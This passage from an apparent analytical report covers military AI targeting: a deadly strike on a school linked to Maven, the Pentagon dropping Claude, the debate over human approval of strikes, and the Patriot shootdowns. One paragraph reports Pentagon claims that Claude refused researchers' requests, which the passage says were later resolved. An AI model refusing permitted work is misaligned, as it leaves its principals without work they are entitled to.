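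The officials claim only that staff trusted the software to perform a check it did not perform, which is narrower than the headlines about an AI strike. If they are right, a slower system that read the same database might have produced the same target, but staff would have had more time and perhaps less confidence. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

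The account also resembles what accident theory predicts for systems without slack. None of the failures (the outdated entry, the unconnected log, the hurry and the missing reviewers) would have been disastrous alone, but together they led to the deaths of many children at a school. One case can't confirm the theory, and this one is known mostly from anonymous officials who may want to spread the blame.

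Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. It can only find contradictions in data that Maven receives, so to flag the school it would have needed the analyst's 2019 remarks, a current image or a public source such as the school's website.

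In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Officials say the investigation has been almost complete for months. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

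### Taking Claude out of Maven

The Pentagon entered the war under an order to remove Claude, which was part of its targeting software and the only leading language model on its classified networks. While renegotiating a contract from July 2025, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. He then designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

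The Pentagon argues that a supplier must not be able to limit a lawful operation, and that a model that refuses a request in combat could get people killed. It cited one case in which Claude declined to answer researchers at an agency and another in which Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI policy, and that the law covers malicious suppliers and Anthropic is not one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

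The courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on a designation under one law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under another law, which defines risk more broadly. It held that the government need not show bad intent. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing.

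Meanwhile the military kept using Claude, including in operations against Iran. The end-of-August deadline passed, and about eight months after the designation, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* reports that several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that use had continued until about a week earlier. Sankar says that Maven now runs on models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and that the change did not disrupt operations.

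The eight-month delay gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace one component of a fielded system. It is longer than most countermeasures reportedly took to appear in Ukraine. An urgent repair would probably be faster, because the Pentagon was using the model it was removing to fight a war and had to prepare classified networks for the new ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model. On 1 May it had raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight.

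A staff with several models installed can switch to another when it finds one failing. But each model makes its own mistakes, and operators who have learned where Claude goes wrong must learn this again for its successors. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing capacity to match the number of suppliers, and that its strategy requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of release.

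The military would also still depend on Palantir if it changed models. More than 100,000 people use Maven, up from about 20,000 in May 2025 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Those systems were slow and didn't share data, but an enemy who got into one did not automatically gain access to the others.

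## Whether faster war requires taking humans out of decisions

Central Command has promised that people will always make the final decision about what to strike in Iran. Others doubt that any force could keep that promise in a faster war. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published in the U.S. Army War College's journal, Thomas Adams argued that weapons were becoming too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cited speed when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots on 30 September 2026. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

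The argument for taking people out of the decision to strike has three steps:

1. The side that completes its kill chain faster wins.
2. Human approval is the slowest step in the kill chain.
3. A force that wants to win must therefore let machines approve strikes.

Wood and colleagues point out that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. The same is true of arguments for using it, so a conclusion about a ship under missile attack may not hold for a staff choosing buildings to bomb.

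### Missiles, swarms and cut links

The argument for taking humans out is strongest in missile defence. Because of the Earth's curve, a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying five metres above the waves at about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second then arrives in about 90 seconds, and one at 800 metres a second in 35. If eight missiles come at once and an officer takes ten seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after 80 seconds, barely in time for the slow missiles and far too late for the fast ones. Navies therefore have weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which can search, track and fire by itself once the crew has switched it on. The crew still decides, but only once for the whole attack, before the missiles appear.

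In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the radio link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's drones, since most become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. A typical strike with one first-person-view drone also takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande expect future wars to produce more data and faster decisions than such crews can handle.

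Their staffing figures support automating the flying more than the approval of targets. At three to six people each, 200 drones would need 600 to 1,200 people, but only 200 of them would be commanders. Software that flew the drones would free most of the rest. If a commander needed 30 seconds for each of 200 targets, one person would take 100 minutes and ten people would take ten minutes. Ten minutes may be too long for a swarm that arrives all at once, though a commander could approve a group of targets together, such as every vehicle in a column.

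Cut communication links are a harder problem, but terminal guidance in Ukraine already solves part of it, because the pilot picks the target before the link fails. If a drone finds a target after losing contact, a commander can only have approved it in advance, by describing the kind of target to attack.

### Whether the faster side wins

Faster execution wins when a force has the right response but would otherwise be too late, as with the missile and the ship. In other cases it may not help much. American forces struck about 13,000 Iranian targets in 38 days, but Iran kept firing for months afterwards.

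Bondar and Mande make a better version of the claim, based on learning. They argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. Their evidence is mixed, since they also write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. But the underlying point is sound, because a force that uses a system in combat finds faults that testers miss.

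A force can get that knowledge without letting machines approve strikes, and letting them do so may not produce much of it. A force learns from a strike only if somebody finds out what the strike hit and why. Bondar and Mande themselves call for systematic analysis after each mission and want the American military to introduce autonomy first in its own training exercises, where mistakes do less harm. If both sides remove their pauses, neither gains a speed advantage, and both have less time to notice a mistake.

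### Whether approval is the slowest step

Planning and flight often take much longer than approval. The U.S. Air Force needs 72 to 96 hours to prepare a normal day of air operations. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes 68 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. If a commander takes ten minutes to approve the strike, removing the commander shortens approval and flight from 78 minutes to 68.

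The time approval takes matters more when the target is a launcher about to drive away and an armed drone is already overhead. The Air Force acknowledges that the step containing the legal and civilian-harm checks can be the longest in the process. Most of that time is spent establishing facts such as who is in a building and what stands next to it. A machine would need the same facts. It could save time by gathering them faster than people can or by skipping them, and a force that measures only speed would find it hard to tell which it had done.

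A commander can also decide beforehand which kinds of target a unit may attack, where and for how long. An army can give authority to more people at lower levels, as mission command does, so that attacks don't have to wait for one general's approval.

### When a second look is worth the delay

Suppose software recommends targets and a share p of the recommendations is wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones. Each wrong strike does harm H. Waiting for the reviewer loses a share d of the right targets, and each lost target costs L. Review is worthwhile when

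p × c × H > (1 − p) × d × L.

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the setting.

| Setting | p | c | d | Review is worthwhile if H is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flying at a ship | 1% | 40% | 90% | 223 × L |
| Building on a planned target list | 5% | 40% | 1% | 0.5 × L |
| The same building, with a rushed reviewer | 5% | 2% | 1% | 9.5 × L |
| Mobile launcher among decoys | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 × L |

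Shooting down a friendly aircraft is terrible, but it is hardly 223 times worse than losing a ship, so the ship's crew should let the defences fire. For the building, review makes sense even if a wrong strike does only half as much harm as losing the target. The formula leaves out valid targets that the reviewer rejects by mistake. It also gives every wrong strike the same weight, whether it wastes a missile on a decoy or kills children in a school.

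The opponent can change these numbers. Decoys raise p, which favours review, while launchers that hide again within minutes raise d, which favours speed. An opponent who knows how a force weighs review against speed can push it towards whichever suits the opponent better.

### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose study of military information systems appears earlier, give a theoretical reason to expect people to matter more as AI improves. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a tree is a launcher, and judgement means deciding what the outcomes are worth. In the formula above, better software can lower p, but somebody still has to decide how bad H and L are.

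Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. When software proposes hundreds of targets, for example, someone has to judge whether each is worth striking. They expect full automation to work where data are good and judgement is easy to state in advance. War often meets neither condition, and because an AI-assisted force depends on both data and judgement, its opponents will attack its data and try to confuse its judgement.

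This is a convincing argument for having people in the organisation, but not necessarily for having them approve every strike. A navy, for example, can decide years ahead that its ships should shoot down incoming missiles. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before armed forces began to use language-model agents, which can break a commander's goal into smaller ones and so make choices that resemble judgement. Such an agent is predicting what the commander would want, and its prediction is most likely to fail when the commander's aims change, for instance when a government decides mid-campaign to seek a ceasefire.

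### Deception, fatigue and rushed review

Critics of automation also argue that deception works better against machines, because a trick that works on one copy of a model works on every copy. The Marines who fooled a robot with a cardboard box thought of the trick after watching it for only six days. But people are easy to deceive too. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders that the Normandy landing was a diversion, and the Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Israeli officers misread Hamas's preparations without relying on an algorithm.

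The number of independent opinions matters more than whether they come from people. If a decoy fools each of three analysts 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, it fools all three less than 3% of the time. A decoy that fools one copy of a model also fools other copies looking at the same image. Analysts lose their advantage if they share an assumption, as they did in Israel, or if they see only the software's picture of the target. Reviewers help most when they have information the software lacks.

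On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning that the United States had launched five missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. One good guess doesn't show how often people guess well, but the satellite system had no way to consider how odd a five-missile attack would be.

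Some defenders of human control add that people are the ones who adapt. People did adapt in Ukraine and the Mojave Desert, but those who changed drone frequencies or cooled antennas with wet T-shirts were not approving strikes. Adaptation needs people who see the results and have the authority to change the method. Approvers can still help, because they may be the first to notice that the recommendations have become strange. A force that removes them needs somebody else to check a sample of strikes for failures, or it will take longer to correct its mistakes.

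People also get tired. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a psychologist working for the Royal Air Force, found that people watching for rare signals missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Hurried reviewers may also approve decisions without properly checking them. At the rate claimed for Maven, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine (*'Lavender'*, 2024) that early in the Gaza war they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. They said they mostly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the officers were right, human approval of each strike caught hardly any of the program's errors.

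### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system is the best-studied case of people supervising a fast, automated weapon. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence summarised its inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles covered many types worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew requested the jet's identification signal but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to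 decide, and fired in what they thought was self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

The battery was also working alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. These poor links left the crew with less information for catching the system's mistake, although advocates of autonomy cite cut communications as a reason to let a system act by itself.

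In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that after the Tornado was lost, crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile seemed to appear, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired, and the F/A-18 was lost. The standby precaution meant that a routine order to prepare the launchers also allowed them to fire, the kind of unplanned interaction that accident theory warns about.

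The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in January 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. Including the two friendly aircraft, 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements hit the wrong side. The board attributed this partly to the volume of air traffic, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the month of major combat and even a tiny error rate would eventually produce a disaster. It also found that the identification system worked badly and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

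The Patriot record supports both sides. Automation stopped fast missiles that people might have missed, and it killed three allied airmen while people were formally in charge. More human control would have helped only if the crews also had better information and a reason to doubt the screen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system's problems for years, similarly argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising such a weapon takes much more expertise than the Army's routine training gave its crews.

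### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and offered some of them advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, a bias that levelled off among people who knew the most. People's reliance on advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

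A little training may therefore be more dangerous than none or a lot. Many people who have started using Maven since 2025 may know just enough to trust it. But the participants were ordinary adults who faced no danger, and nobody was trying to fool the algorithm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the U.S. Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is a reason for some optimism about trained officers, but it doesn't rule out deference under pressure, like that of the War College player who defended a plan because the machine had said it was okay.

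The paper also warns that senior officers' decisions about how to use AI could cause errors that an observer might blame on an individual's bias. The Patriot case fits this description, because the Army had trained the crew to trust the software and people outside the crew had set the broad criteria. An experiment that tests one person at a screen would miss both causes.

### Command instead of control

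Two recent proposals try to keep people responsible without making them approve each action. The usual standard in debates about autonomous weapons is meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) define this control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Drawing on earlier definitions, they say it requires trained operators who have clear information and the time and means to step in, a predictable and well-tested system, and clear accountability from design to retirement. They consider it self-defeating to build an autonomous system and then limit it to what a supervisor can follow. They also note that an enemy will attack the link that continuous control depends on.

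One proposal is to apply mission command to machines. The commander states the purpose of the operation, the desired result and the limits, and the machine decides how to act within them. The philosopher Kate Devitt suggests a related idea modeled on medicine, where patients write instructions in advance for situations in which they can't speak. A commander would similarly specify in advance what a system may do in a range of situations.

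Mission command suits a drone that has lost its link, but it relies on subordinates who notice when their orders no longer fit. Van Riper's loose orders worked in 2002 because his officers could fill in what he had left out. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines cannot take part in mutual trust in the human sense, and that complex surroundings make a machine more likely to misread its orders or exceed them. An opponent would try to create such surroundings. Until a machine can recognise that the situation has changed, its instructions need a rule for stopping and narrow limits on area, time and type of target. Commanding a machine this way is a lot like controlling it in advance.

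Hepworth and colleagues also argue that responsibility cannot disappear, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. They are right about the chain, but it doesn't ensure that anyone accepts responsibility. Human decisions also led to the strike on the school at Minab, and nearly nine months later the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) focuses on when to trust a system rather than where to place humans in the decision process. He argues that reliability, transparency and past performance are not enough to justify trusting systems that work with probabilities and are often opaque. He would judge whether a system fits its environment well enough to support sound judgement, and he distinguishes representational, inferential and adaptive fit.

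The three kinds of fit apply to the cases here. A targeting database that lists a school as a naval base represents the world wrongly. Patriot's missile criteria led to bad inferences in a war where almost everything in the sky was friendly. A targeting model that keeps failing after the enemy has changed its camouflage adapts badly. Judging fit is better than asking how accurate a system was last year, since an opponent can make last year's accuracy irrelevant. Two officers could easily disagree about whether a system fits, but for adaptive fit they could measure counter time and correction time.

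### What American rules require in late 2026

No American statute requires a person to approve each conventional strike. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate.

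Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiment, was the official in charge when the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review defences that operators supervise and that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, where the case for speed is strongest.

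A weapon needs a new review if its users expect enemy countermeasures that differ substantially from those it was approved to face. This rule makes sense against an opponent who adapts, but if the enemy found a new countermeasure every few weeks, the reviews could take longer than the software fixes. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

Maven falls outside the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons as long as a person decides on each target. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as drones and munitions. Their proposal would subject the kill chain to the same reviews as a missile, though they advocate more autonomy. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours an update for a similar reason, that people cannot agree on what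 "autonomous weapons" means.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for AI systems that are robust even outside their intended operating conditions, and that people can monitor and correct. In early December there seemed to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the revision. A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he also asked whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to make allies stop hosting American forces.

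The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo and lack the force of an instruction. In a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten AI projects, published on 14 October, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. A system that nobody monitors after deployment could keep failing long after an opponent has countered it.

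Congress may go further. In June, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways for operators to supervise and stop autonomous systems, records of how the systems chose targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also require Pentagon testers to check that the systems work "against adaptive adversaries", and forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, and the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon.

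Neither version was law by late November. The House passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text is largely based on, is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

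Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building its new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs.
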